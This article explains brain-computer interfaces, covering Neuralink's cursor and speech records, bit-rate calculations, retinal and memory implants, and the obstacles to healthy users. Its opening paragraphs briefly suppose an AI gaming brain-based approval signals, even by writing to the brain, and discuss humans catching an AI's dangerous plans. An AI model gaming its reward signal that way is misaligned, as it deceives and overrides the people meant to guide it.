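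Using brain signals to guide an AI would work best if the brain stored its basic values separately from its habits and plans, which niplav thinks is unlikely. The signal might show that a person enjoys the thought of quitting a job without showing whether quitting would be good for them. An AI that had learned to seek strong approval signals might also be able to produce the signal more easily than the outcome, especially if it could write to the brain.

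A person with a fast link might also follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and catch a dangerous plan before the AI carried it out. Or people could do the long-term planning themselves and leave only short tasks to the machine, so the AI never had to form ambitious plans of its own. Both ideas give the human a definite job, which most descriptions of the merge don't. But an AI that thinks much faster than its supervisor would have to wait, and firms in a hurry would again be tempted to skip the wait.

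The other hope is that interfaces would make alignment researchers smarter. An implant might let them hold eleven items in mind instead of about seven, or pass a complicated model to a colleague without explaining it. This would help even if AI soon overtook them, provided they solved alignment first. But smarter people would also speed up AI development, as Bostrom warned. niplav thinks this might be avoided if implants increased wisdom as well as intelligence, or if a company with a large lead supplied its devices only to people working on safety.

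A company that did so would have to turn away most potential customers, and Musk wanted implants for everyone who asked. After weighing these arguments, niplav valued interface research about one and a half times as highly as before, but still expected more from interpretability. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI systems, and it doesn't require access to anyone's brain.

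## How much information implants get out of the brain

Musk wants an implant that sends information out of the brain far faster than fingers can. Yudkowsky and Soares thought implants were still a long way from beating a mouse or a keyboard. By late 2026, the best-performing patients could control a cursor slightly better than most people can with a mouse, and a few could produce text faster than most people type. The fastest speech implants still ran at about half the speed of ordinary conversation.

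### From spikes to a moving cursor

Researchers call the electrical pulse of a single nerve cell a "spike". Most implants for movement and speech sit in or on the motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans and controls movements. Many cells there have a preferred direction, meaning that they spike fastest when a person tries to move a hand that way, such as upwards or to the right. These preferences survive paralysis, so an attempted movement still produces a recognisable pattern of spikes even if the command never reaches the muscles.

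Neuralink's *Pager Plays MindPong* explains how a monkey played the video game Pong through an implant with 1,024 electrodes:

1. The implant amplifies the voltage at each electrode and picks out the spikes.
2. Every 25 milliseconds, it sends the number of spikes on each electrode to a computer by Bluetooth.
3. The computer adds up the recent counts over several periods, from the last 25 milliseconds to the last 250, because cells differ in their timing.
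4. The decoder multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results together to get a speed in each direction.
5. The cursor, or the paddle in Pong, moves at that speed until the next counts arrive.

Suppose one electrode usually detects five spikes in a quarter of a second, but nine when the user tries to move up. A second electrode's count drops from five to two. To estimate upward speed, the decoder gives the first electrode's count a positive weight and the second's a negative one. Cells fire irregularly, so neither electrode is reliable alone, but many of the errors cancel out when the decoder combines counts from hundreds of electrodes.

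Finding the right weights is called calibration. With the monkey, Neuralink's engineers compared the spikes with the movements of a joystick. A paralysed person can't move a joystick, so the computer moves the cursor to a series of targets while the person imagines guiding it. The computer then searches for weights that would have turned the person's spikes into those movements.

The weights soon go out of date because electrodes shift slightly and the signals from individual cells change, so users have to recalibrate regularly. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that Neuralink's participants spent about 55 minutes a week on calibration, mostly in daily sessions of about ten minutes.

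In autumn 2026 Neuralink reported a way to reduce calibration. It had more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, most without labels showing what the person was trying to do. A neural network can still learn from such recordings which patterns tend to occur together, much as a language model learns from text that nobody has annotated. The network converts the shifting signals into a steadier summary, so the decoder only has to learn how that summary relates to movement. Some participants could cut calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its calibration.

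Antipov (2026) explains in *Рекорд мозга* that the networks learned from each participant's own recordings. Neuralink wants to combine everyone's data so that a new user could start with a working decoder, but Łysoń notes that the combined models have not yet improved live control. This partly supports Bostrom's view that brains have no standard format. Movement should be an easy case because people's arms work in much the same way, whereas their ideas about dogs or chemistry may have less in common.

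### What 11.32 bits per second means

The same announcement included a record for cursor control. A participant known as P15 reached 11.32 bits per second, beating the company's previous best of 10.39. Neuralink measures this with Webgrid, a game in which the player clicks targets on a grid as quickly as possible. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* traces the method to Stanford researchers, who defined the bit rate as follows:

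**bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ time in seconds**

N is the number of possible targets. The logarithm gives the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick one, so doubling the number of targets adds one bit to each selection. The formula subtracts 1 from N because its designers had in mind on-screen keyboards with a delete key. They subtracted wrong selections from correct ones because a typist must make another selection to delete a wrong letter. If the wrong selections outnumber the correct ones, the score is zero.

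The grid on Neuralink's *Play Webgrid* page has 35 rows and 35 columns, or 1,225 squares. Each net correct selection counts as log₂(1,224), or about 10.26 bits. The record of 11.32 bits per second therefore equals 1.10 net correct selections per second, or 66 a minute. P15 could have reached it with, for example, 69 correct clicks and 3 wrong ones in a minute.

This assumes P15 played on the same grid with only one type of click. Neuralink gives extra credit for choosing correctly between types, such as left and right, which would reduce the number of selections needed per second. A 30-by-30 grid would raise that number to 1.15. In each case, the record requires hitting a tiny square about once a second.

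That rate is higher than most people reach with a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives a typical range of 8 to 10 bits per second for mouse users without a disability. But the best score by a Neuralink employee with a mouse was 17.1, so the implant has not outperformed a skilled mouse user.

Only a tiny fraction of the data the implant records becomes useful output. According to ElonX, the electrodes collect about 200 million bits per second, and the Bluetooth link can carry about 1 million. At P15's record rate, the electrodes would have collected about 18 million bits for each useful one. Most of those bits come from background voltage between spikes or from activity unrelated to the cursor. An implant's raw data rate is therefore a very poor guide to how much its user can communicate.

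Neuralink's scores have risen mainly through better software and practice. Arbaugh, its first patient, set a record of 4.6 bits per second in his first research session in 2024 and later reached 8.0, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). In between, some of the threads that carry the electrodes slipped out of his brain, and his daily best fell to about 2 bits per second. Engineers made the recording software more sensitive and improved the decoder, and by July he had reached 9.51 with only about 15 per cent of his electrodes active. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics* lists top scores of 10.08 and 10.39 for two people who received implants in 2025.

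In an interview that summer (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk expected speeds of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million in five years. The record has since risen by 19 per cent. A million bits per second would be about 88,000 times the current record.

### Letters, then words

Most people want to use an implant to write and talk. BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals, has tested implants in paralysed people since 2004. Its early participants typed by moving a cursor to letters on a screen. This method has usually been limited to about 40 correct characters a minute, or 8 words at five characters per word.

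In 2021 Stanford researchers published a faster method. A man with a paralysed hand imagined writing letters with a pen, and the decoder recognised each letter from the attempted strokes. He reached 90 characters a minute. The method was faster because he didn't have to steer a cursor to each letter, and because the curves of different letters produce more distinctive patterns of brain activity than straight movements towards keys.

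Attempted typing has since become slightly faster than attempted handwriting. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two participants tried to move their fingers as if using an ordinary keyboard. The faster one reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) gives the word error rate as 1.6 per cent. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of intended words. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences. Neuralink's participants have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla North.

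Decoding attempted speech brought a larger gain. As a person tries to talk, the decoder estimates which phoneme they are attempting at each moment (phonemes are the sounds that make up words, such as the three in "cat"). Language software then looks for the sentence that best fits the sequence of sounds. The first such system to work in a person who couldn't speak appeared in 2021 with a vocabulary of 50 words, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man*.

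Two teams published much faster systems in 2023. At Stanford, a decoder turned a woman's attempts to speak into words at 62 words a minute. She had ALS, and the decoder chose from 125,000 words with an error rate of 23.8 per cent. At the University of California, San Francisco, a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke reached 78 words a minute through electrodes on the surface of her brain, and an animated face spoke for her. About a quarter of her decoded words were wrong too, and errors at that rate make conversation frustrating.

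Researchers at the University of California, Davis, largely solved the accuracy problem for one man, Casey Harrell, who has ALS. His accuracy with the 125,000-word vocabulary was 90.2 per cent in his second session. It later rose to 97.5 per cent, according to Yehya, who reported on 84 sessions over 32 weeks. He was slower than the 2023 participants, at 31.6 words a minute.

Harrell then used the device at home without researchers present. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he produced 2 million words, at 56 words a minute and with 99 per cent accuracy in controlled tests. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, reports that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, or between six and seven hours a day. This is the best evidence so far that a speech implant can work as an everyday tool. His output averaged about 9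 words a minute over all those hours, since people in conversation also listen, pause and do other things.

On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced the first results of its own speech trial. In the first week of use, one participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, with a word error rate of 5.8 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). Neuralink hasn't disclosed whether the participant copied sentences from a screen or chose their own words. 江流川 adds that 75 words a minute could be an average or a peak. At an error rate of 5.8 per cent, about one word in 17 is wrong, so if errors fell at random, about half of twelve-word sentences would contain at least one.

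In all of these speech systems, the person tries to move their mouth or throat. In 2025, Stanford researchers tested implants in four people with severe paralysis who only imagined saying sentences. Imagined speech produced a weaker version of the motor cortex pattern for attempted speech. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the decoder got 26 to 54 per cent of words wrong, depending on the participant. Imagined speech is less tiring for people who find it hard to attempt each word, but it is much harder to decode. The researchers also found that the implants could pick up some words the participants had not meant to communicate, and tested an imagined password that switched the decoder on.

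### How many bits are in 75 words a minute?

There are two reasonable ways to convert Neuralink's speech result into bits, and they differ by a factor of almost three.

The first estimate treats all 125,000 words as equally likely. Picking one takes log₂(125,000) ≈ 17 bits. At 75 words a minute, or 1.25 a second, that is 21 bits per second.

The second measure counts only the information a reader couldn't have predicted. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of English texts, and he estimated from their success that each letter carries roughly one bit. An average word has about five letters and a space, so 75 words a minute is 7.5 characters per second, or about 7.5 bits per second. Leaving out the wrong words reduces this to about 7.

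The gap exists because English is predictable. After "I'd like a glass of", almost anyone can guess that the next word is "water", "wine" or one of a few others. Hearing "water" then tells the listener very little, even though the dictionary contains 124,999 other words. On the second count, an average word carries about 6 bits. The other 11 of the 17 bits come from knowledge of the language, which a computer can have without reading anyone's brain.

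A speech implant relies heavily on knowledge of language. In the 2023 Stanford study, the decoder got about one phoneme in five wrong. If errors were independent, a four-phoneme word would come out right only 41 per cent of the time, yet about 76 per cent of the words in the decoded sentences were right. When the researchers ran the same recordings through a better language model, the word error rate fell from 23.8 to 17.4 per cent without any new information from the brain. In the Davis system, according to *A Lost Voice Regained*, software listed the 100 most likely sentences, and a large language model helped to rank them.

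The results are still legitimate. People also use context to understand a friend on a bad phone line, and Harrell presumably cares more about his conversation than about where each bit came from. But the second count is a fairer measure of a person's output, because a prediction the computer could make by itself isn't a message from the user.

The language model also can't do much to separate "I can take aspirin" from "I can't take aspirin", since both are good English. It helps least when the user has something unusual to say, because it favours the ordinary sentence over the strange one when the signal is unclear. A scientist with a new idea would have this problem. The thoughts that might make a merged person superintelligent would presumably be hard for existing software to predict, so the implant would have to get more of their content from the brain.

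The table shows the main results counted the second way, leaving out wrong words where the error rate is known. The last two rows give approximate figures for people without paralysis.

| Method | Speed | Word error rate | Useful bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor on a screen keyboard | 40 correct characters a minute | – | 0.7 |
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | – | 1.5 |
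| Attempted finger typing, 2026 | 110 characters a minute | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Attempted speech, Stanford, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Attempted speech, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 words a minute | About 25% | 5.9 |
| Attempted speech, Davis, 2024 | 31.6 words a minute | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| Attempted speech at home, Davis, 2026 | 56 words a minute | 1% in tests | 5.5 |
| Attempted speech, Neuralink, 2026 | 75 words a minute | 5.8% | 7.1 |
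| Ordinary keyboard | About 50 words a minute | – | 5 |
| Ordinary speech | About 160 words a minute | – | 16 |

P15's record of 11.32 bits per second doesn't belong in this table because Webgrid chooses its targets at random. Each selection therefore carries the full 10.26 bits, while a letter of English carries about one. If P15 used a screen keyboard at the same pace of 66 selections a minute, the output would be 66 characters a minute, or 1.1 bits per second on the table's count. The larger keys would be easier to hit, so the real figure might be higher, but it would still be far below the figure for speech. Neuralink's speech result is also higher than its cursor record on the first count, which treats all choices as equally likely, at 21 bits per second compared with 11.

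Tests also differ in other ways. Copying a sentence from a screen is easier than composing one, and a peak score on a good day is higher than an average over months at home. A small vocabulary makes errors rarer, but each word also carries less information, only 5.6 bits with 50 equally likely words. Comparing two laboratories by their headline numbers can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

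### Would more electrodes raise the rate?

A decoder can't recover information that the electrodes never recorded, so companies compete to add electrodes. The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated that the number of neurons recorded at once doubles every 7.4 years. Electrode counts in human implants have grown slightly faster. BrainGate's first participant had 96 electrodes in 2004, and Arbaugh received 1,024 twenty years later, a doubling about every six years.

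Researchers have recorded many more neurons in animals. In 2021 a team at Rockefeller University used a microscope to follow about a million neurons at once in mice whose active cells glowed. Neuralink's team once thought a world-changing interface might need that many. But the microscope measured each cell only about twice a second, far too slowly to detect single spikes, and the method required genetically modified brain cells.

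The evidence that more electrodes help is mixed. Researchers in the 2023 Stanford study estimated that doubling the number of electrodes would nearly halve the word error rate, but Arbaugh came close to the later cursor records with about 150 working electrodes. These results are compatible because moving a cursor in two dimensions requires only a few numbers at a time, which a modest sample of cells can supply, while telling apart dozens of speech sounds takes more detail. ElonX reports that the researchers behind the bit rate formula expected each additional electrode to contribute less than the one before.

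Paradromics, an American company, has recorded the highest bit rate, in sheep, using an implant with electrodes that go into the cortex. It reports more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 with a delay of 11. A longer delay raises the rate because the system can collect more spikes before decoding them. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) compares this result with estimates of about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the brain's surface and 1 for electrodes inside a blood vessel.

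The company played the sheep rapid sequences of tones and used activity in the part of the brain that handles hearing to work out which tones they had heard. This is a sensible test of the electrodes and the decoder, and it shows that an implant can extract information more than ten times as fast as in P15's cursor record. It doesn't show that a person could *produce* 200 bits per second, because the sheep only had to listen, while a person with an implant has to decide what to do and then attempt it.

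The present approach may have a maximum speed, because implants in the motor cortex read movements that the user is trying to make. Even with a nearly perfect decoder, the user can't go faster than they can attempt those movements. More electrodes could bring a speech implant up to the speed of speech, but going much faster would require reading something other than attempted speech, and the error rates for imagined speech show how difficult that is.

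In September 2026, Paradromics announced that the first participant in human tests of its implant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone in her own choice of words (Paradromics (2026)). According to a later announcement, the company's electrodes have recorded steadily in two sheep for more than four years (Paradromics (2026)).

### Reading from outside the head

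Healthy people would be more likely to use a device that needed no surgery. But the skull blurs together the electrical signals of millions of cells, so sensors outside it can't pick out single spikes. Meta has tried to compensate with AI. The first version of its Brain2Qwerty system, from 2025, was trained on recordings of 35 healthy volunteers who typed sentences while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields. On average, the system got 32 per cent of the characters wrong. With scalp electrodes, which are cheaper and much more portable, it got 67 per cent wrong.

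Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* presented further work on the system in June 2026 as a path to communication without surgery. Even an imperfect decoder could be valuable to someone who can't move or speak. But the volunteers in the original experiment were typing on a real keyboard, which already recorded exactly what the system was meant to reconstruct from their brain activity. The scanner was also a large machine in a magnetically shielded room.

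### Implants against hands, voices and Vinge's estimate

Yudkowsky and Soares were too pessimistic about how well implants can compete with hand-operated controls, at least in the best cases. P15 scored above the typical range for a computer mouse, and Harrell reached 56 words a minute at home, slightly faster than an average typist.

Implants compare much less favourably with speech. Neuralink's participant produced words at a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation, while a healthy person can already dictate to a phone at full speed. Tesla North reports that Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, which would come close to normal speech and transform many patients' lives. A healthy customer could use the implant to dictate without being overheard, but no faster than by speaking.

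Vinge suggested 100 bits per second as a low rate that would still be of great use to stroke patients. By the grid formula, P15 reached about a ninth of that. Decoded speech scores higher on a more generous count of five bits per character, which makes 100 bits per second equal to about 200 words a minute. On that count, Neuralink's 75 words a minute is 37.5 bits per second before errors, over a third of Vinge's figure. He was right that a slow link would be useful, and language models have made it useful at a lower rate than he expected. For a healthy person trying to keep up with AI, the relevant comparison is ordinary speech, which carries about 16 bits per second on the stricter count, and no implant has yet matched that rate.

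## Putting information into the brain, and the step from patients to healthy users

Musk's third layer of the mind would need to send information into the brain as well as read it out. Devices that write to the nervous system are older than those that read from it and have helped far more people. They work best in the ear and the eye, and less reliably the closer they get to the parts of the brain involved in memory and reasoning.

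### Why writing is cruder than reading

The current from an electrode spreads in every direction. It triggers nearby cells and passing fibres that lead elsewhere, so a single pulse can set off hundreds of cells that have nothing in common except their position. Recordings also mix signals from many cells, but a decoder can combine many electrodes so that the errors cancel out, whereas a pulse that has set off the wrong cells can't be undone.

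Small differences in where the brain is stimulated can greatly change the effect. *Why does invasive brain stimulation sometimes improve memory and sometimes impair it?* (Mohan and Jacobs, 2024) describes a patient who recalled memories from high school when doctors stimulated one spot on the cortex, but not when they stimulated the spots around it.

Light can be more selective, because scientists can give certain cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein so that only those cells respond to a flash. But this requires gene therapy, and light doesn't travel far through brain tissue. Focused ultrasound can reach deep into the brain through the skull without surgery or new genes, but it acts on a spot a few millimetres wide, which contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells.

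Even with better aim, engineers would still have to work out what to write. A decoder can learn to read brain activity from the user's attempts at known sentences. Writing a thought requires a pattern of spikes that will make someone think it, and engineers can only search for one by trying patterns and asking the person what happened. That is practical for a spot of light in the visual field, but nobody knows which patterns to try first for a fact about organic chemistry. Mohan and Jacobs note that researchers can't yet tell which of the brain's electrical signals matter most in forming a new memory.

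### Ears, eyes and fingertips

More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people. A processor splits sound into frequency bands, and a string of up to 22 electrodes in the inner ear stimulates the hearing nerve. The inner ear sorts sounds by pitch along its length, so engineers only have to send each band to the right place. Many users can follow speech in a quiet room without lip-reading. Music and speech in noisy restaurants are much harder to make out, partly because the current spreads so widely that 22 electrodes convey only about as much detail as eight separate ones would.

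The retinal implant PRIMA also relies on healthy tissue to interpret its signals. It is for people with geographic atrophy, an advanced form of macular degeneration that kills the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina but spares the cells they send signals to. A surgeon slides a chip two millimetres square under the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and the glasses project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. Each of the chip's 378 pixels turns the light into pulses of current that stimulate the surviving cells.

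*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 people with an average age of 79 who received the chip. Of the 32 tested after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart. The average gain was about 25 letters, roughly twice what magnifying aids usually provide. Most participants read letters, numbers or words at home, although questionnaire answers showed no change in how much their poor sight affected their lives. The manufacturer, Science Corp. (2026), later announced an average gain of 29 letters after three years. But that figure covers only 18 of the original 38 participants, so it may leave out people who did badly.

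Much of the improvement depended on the glasses' zoom. Without it, participants' sight was almost exactly as sharp as the pixel size allows, about 20/417, meaning they had to be 20 feet from something a normal eye could make out at 417. The glasses refresh the picture 30 times a second. If each pixel were either on or off, the chip could transmit at most 378 × 30 = 11,340 bits per second, about a thousandth of Bostrom's figure for a healthy retina. Shades of grey would raise this several times over, but the chip would still give anyone with working eyes much worse vision than they already have.

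People whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work at all need a device that stimulates the visual cortex. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) describes one from the Illinois Institute of Technology, which surgeons implanted in a third person in October 2026. It has 544 electrodes, more than PRIMA has pixels, but the vision it produces is much cruder. Its developers compare that vision to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander. The implant doesn't let users read, recognise faces or give up their canes. PRIMA's signals pass through the rest of the retina and the optic nerve before they reach the cortex, whereas a cortical implant bypasses that processing.

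Neuralink's Blindsight would also stimulate the visual cortex. According to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*, Musk said in June 2025 that one monkey had had a visual implant for about three years, and that the first human implants would follow in six to twelve months. He missed that deadline. In December 2026 he called the first operation imminent, but as zhangguanghua points out, Neuralink had by then published no results from people and registered no trial for restoring sight. American regulators gave Blindsight "breakthrough" status in 2024, which speeds up their review but isn't approval.

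Touch offers the best example so far of reading from and writing to the same person's brain. In 2021, University of Pittsburgh researchers reported on Nathan Copeland, a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. Other electrodes, in the area that handles touch, let him feel when the robotic fingers gripped something. With that feedback, his typical time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. A simple signal was enough, because a person only needs to feel contact and rough pressure to know they can start lifting.

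### Experiments on memory

Stimulation that improved memory would come much closer to amplifying a mind. Most volunteers for such experiments have had severe epilepsy, and their doctors had already implanted electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began.

The best-known experiments concern the hippocampus, a structure that the brain needs in order to form new memories. Researchers at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and the University of Southern California treated it as a circuit with an input region, CA3, and an output region, CA1. Their "memory prosthesis" worked in three steps:

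1. Electrodes recorded spikes in both regions while the patient memorised images on a screen.
2. A computer model learned how activity in CA3 predicts the activity in CA1 that goes with successful memory.
3. In later trials, the computer used live signals from CA3 to calculate that CA1 pattern, and stimulated CA1 with it.

Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that short-term memory improved by 35 to 37 per cent over the patients' own baseline. The effect is large but comes from only eight patients, and a recent review, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, describes it as unproven for larger groups and other tasks. The prosthesis strengthened the storage of whatever the patient was looking at, rather than inserting a particular memory.

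In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) then tried to write specific content into the brain. They worked with 14 patients and five kinds of image: animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient, they identified the spikes that went with each category and removed what the categories had in common. They then stimulated the hippocampus with the "animal" pattern for four seconds while the patient looked at a picture of an animal, and later tested whether the patient recognised the picture.

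Memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and improved almost twice as often as it got worse. In patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, 37.9 per cent of combinations changed, with more than four improvements for each decline. Roeder and colleagues acknowledged that their patterns weren't very accurate. Even a perfect pattern for "animal" would carry far less information than the name of a particular animal, and less still than a course in zoology.

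A simpler method stimulates the brain without trying to imitate its patterns. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (2018), Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues trained a program to recognise when a patient was about to fail to store a word, and stimulated the side of the brain only at those moments. In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (2026), Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues analysed 61 stimulation sessions with 50 patients. Well-timed pulses raised recall by 12.4 per cent, or about one extra word for every eight a patient would have remembered without them. Pulses at random moments made no reliable difference.

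Where the brain is stimulated matters as well as when. In *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, an experiment with 47 patients, stimulation improved memory only near the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. Mohan and Jacobs surveyed the field and listed 12 experiments in which implanted electrodes improved memory and 9 in which they impaired it. Two groups stimulated the same pathway at the same frequency and got opposite results.

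### Has an implant enhanced a healthy person?

No implant has yet raised a healthy person's mental performance above normal. Surgeons don't put electrodes into healthy brains, so the closest evidence comes from how patients with good memories respond to implants.

The evidence so far is discouraging for healthy users. Zhang and colleagues divided their patients by how well they remembered words without stimulation. The weaker group improved by 21.5 per cent, and the stronger group by 2.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. The difference between the groups is probably real. People who score badly on one test tend to do better on the next, which might explain some of it, but the patients who received random pulses showed no such pattern. It is also plausible that a device that corrects lapses would help less when someone has few of them. In Roeder and colleagues' experiment, the half of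 the patients who had normal memory also gained very little.

Experiments in rats are more encouraging. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers recorded hippocampal patterns from trained rats and stimulated untrained rats with them. The untrained rats then did better when they had to remember something over an unfamiliar delay. The recipients were healthy, so this was a kind of enhancement. It is also some evidence against Bostrom's view that brains have no common format. But the task was simple, and the pattern may have carried little content, acting instead as a signal to store something firmly.

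For healthy people, the best candidate is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which sends magnetic pulses through the skull and needs no implant. *A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network* (Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues, 2026) combined trials that stimulated areas connected with the hippocampus in patients and healthy people. Participants' memory for events improved, but their other mental abilities did not. Higher scores on a memory test are a modest start, but if TMS can produce them, an implant would have to do considerably better to justify an operation.

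### How far implants are from healthy customers

Bostrom predicted that enhancement would lag well behind therapy, and the risks patients accept help explain why. In the PRIMA trial, half of the participants had at least one serious adverse event in the first year. Doctors resolved most of the problems within two months. The risk may well seem worth taking to somebody who can't read, but it wouldn't to somebody with good eyesight.

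Brain implants have a better safety record than one might expect, though the data come from very few people. BrainGate's safety report covered 14 participants and more than 12,000 days of use. There were 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious, but no infections inside the skull and no deaths or lasting disability caused by the device. Reliability is a separate problem. To implant Arbaugh's device, a surgeon removed a disc of his skull and a robot sewed the threads into his brain, according to Vance. Some of the threads later slipped out, which didn't hurt him but made his control of the device worse. Electrodes also tend to lose signals as scar tissue forms. By 2022 Copeland had used his implant for just over seven years, a record. A healthy 25-year-old would need either an implant that lasts several times as long or further operations.

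Fewer than 70 people had taken part in trials of implanted brain-computer interfaces by the end of 2023, according to a review by Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal. Neuralink has since implanted devices in just over 30 people, so with other companies' patients the total is probably somewhat above 100. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Neuralink had told investors to expect 11 operations in 2024, 27 in 2025 and 79 in 2026, or 117 in all. That is nearly four times the number Neuralink had reported by November 2026.

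The later target of 20,000 people a year by 2031 looks even more remote. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to AI Shift News, so it has been adding about a dozen a year. To reach 20,000, it would have to double that rate every five or six months for five years. Trial rules limit how many people can receive an experimental device, and the company's waiting list has passed 10,000, so the rate could jump after approval. The first jump might be similar to the one planned for PRIMA, which has been on sale in Europe since July 2026. Its makers planned dozens of operations in 2026 and about 200 in 2027, according to the Chinese news service Cailianshe.

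Approval for patients would not extend to healthy customers. American regulators approve a device for a stated use after weighing its benefits against its risks for the intended users. An implant for healthy people would need its own trials, and an ethics board would have to accept brain surgery on healthy volunteers. One possible way round this is that American doctors may use an approved device for other purposes, so a willing surgeon could give a healthy person an implant designed for paralysis, though the manufacturer couldn't advertise it for that. Science Corporation's route into the American market does not lead towards healthy customers. *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company is applying under an exemption for devices that treat small groups of patients.

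### Films, blood vessels and grafted neurons

Several companies hope to make the operation less drastic. Precision Neuroscience's implant is a thin film that lies on the surface of the brain without piercing it, with up to 1,024 electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) describes a map Precision made by placing films on 70 patients and recording from more than 100,000 locations. The areas for individual fingers were in the same order in different people, which should help engineers build decoders that need less training for each new user. But every patient was already having surgery for some other reason, and regulators have cleared the film only for use in the body for less than 30 days.

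Synchron, another American company, avoids opening the skull. Doctors push a mesh tube with 16 electrodes up through a vein in the neck until it rests beside the motor cortex. In an American trial with six patients, the device caused no deaths or permanent disability within a year. But the electrodes sit behind the wall of a blood vessel, far from most of the cells they are supposed to detect, which helps explain their low bit rate.

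Grafted neurons might avoid this trade-off between safety and information. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design that Neuralink patented in November. Surgeons would lay lab-grown neurons on top of the cortex, and the cells would grow connections down into the brain, so no wire would have to enter it. The cells glow when active, so a camera would read their activity, and a light would write to them by making them fire.

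In Neuralink's experiments, a group of 11 mice learned to control a tone with their grafted cells, performing better than chance by the third day. Sending information into the brain was harder. Only three of seven mice learned to use signals delivered through the graft, after an average of 21 days. Science Corporation is developing a similar device. Its researchers placed about 90,000 neurons on the brains of mice, and five of nine animals learned to report when a light had activated the cells. Max Hodak, who co-founded both companies and now runs Science, hopes to test a version in a person by early 2028.

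This design comes closer than any other to answering Vinge's objection that an adult brain would have no tissue able to interpret a new channel. The graft supplies some tissue, and Science's mice show that an adult brain can learn to use the connection. So far, though, the mice have learned only to detect whether a light is on or off, which is a single bit. The operation would also be hard to reverse once the cells had grown into the brain, which would give healthy people particular reason to hesitate.

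### What would count as the first real enhancement

Suppose 40 healthy adults with good memories had an implant, and neither they nor the people testing them knew on which days it was switched on. If they remembered a fifth more of what they read on the days it was on, month after month, with no loss of attention or judgment, that would be a real enhancement. The gain would have to appear with new material, because better recall of the word lists used to tune the device might be limited to those lists.

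An implant would be of little use as an enhancement if it did something a phone can already do, such as storing a whole book without mistakes. A more valuable implant would improve an ability that its user can't hand over to a phone, such as the number of ideas they can hold in mind and combine while working on an unfamiliar problem. If the aim is superintelligence, the volunteers should already be exceptionally good at this. Otherwise the implant might only produce minds of a calibre that already exists, which is Yudkowsky's objection.

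## Whether a faster link would make people think faster

Musk and his critics agree that people give out information slowly. Musk thinks the fingers are the bottleneck and wants an implant to bypass them. If the brain itself is just as slow, a faster link would do little for anyone who can already type and talk.

The best-known evidence for a slow brain comes from a paper in Neuron. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) draws on measurements made over most of a century and concludes that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second.

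### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. Take an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. By Shannon's estimate, each character of English carries about one bit, so:

**2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second**

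Hitting a key harder adds nothing, because the text comes out the same.

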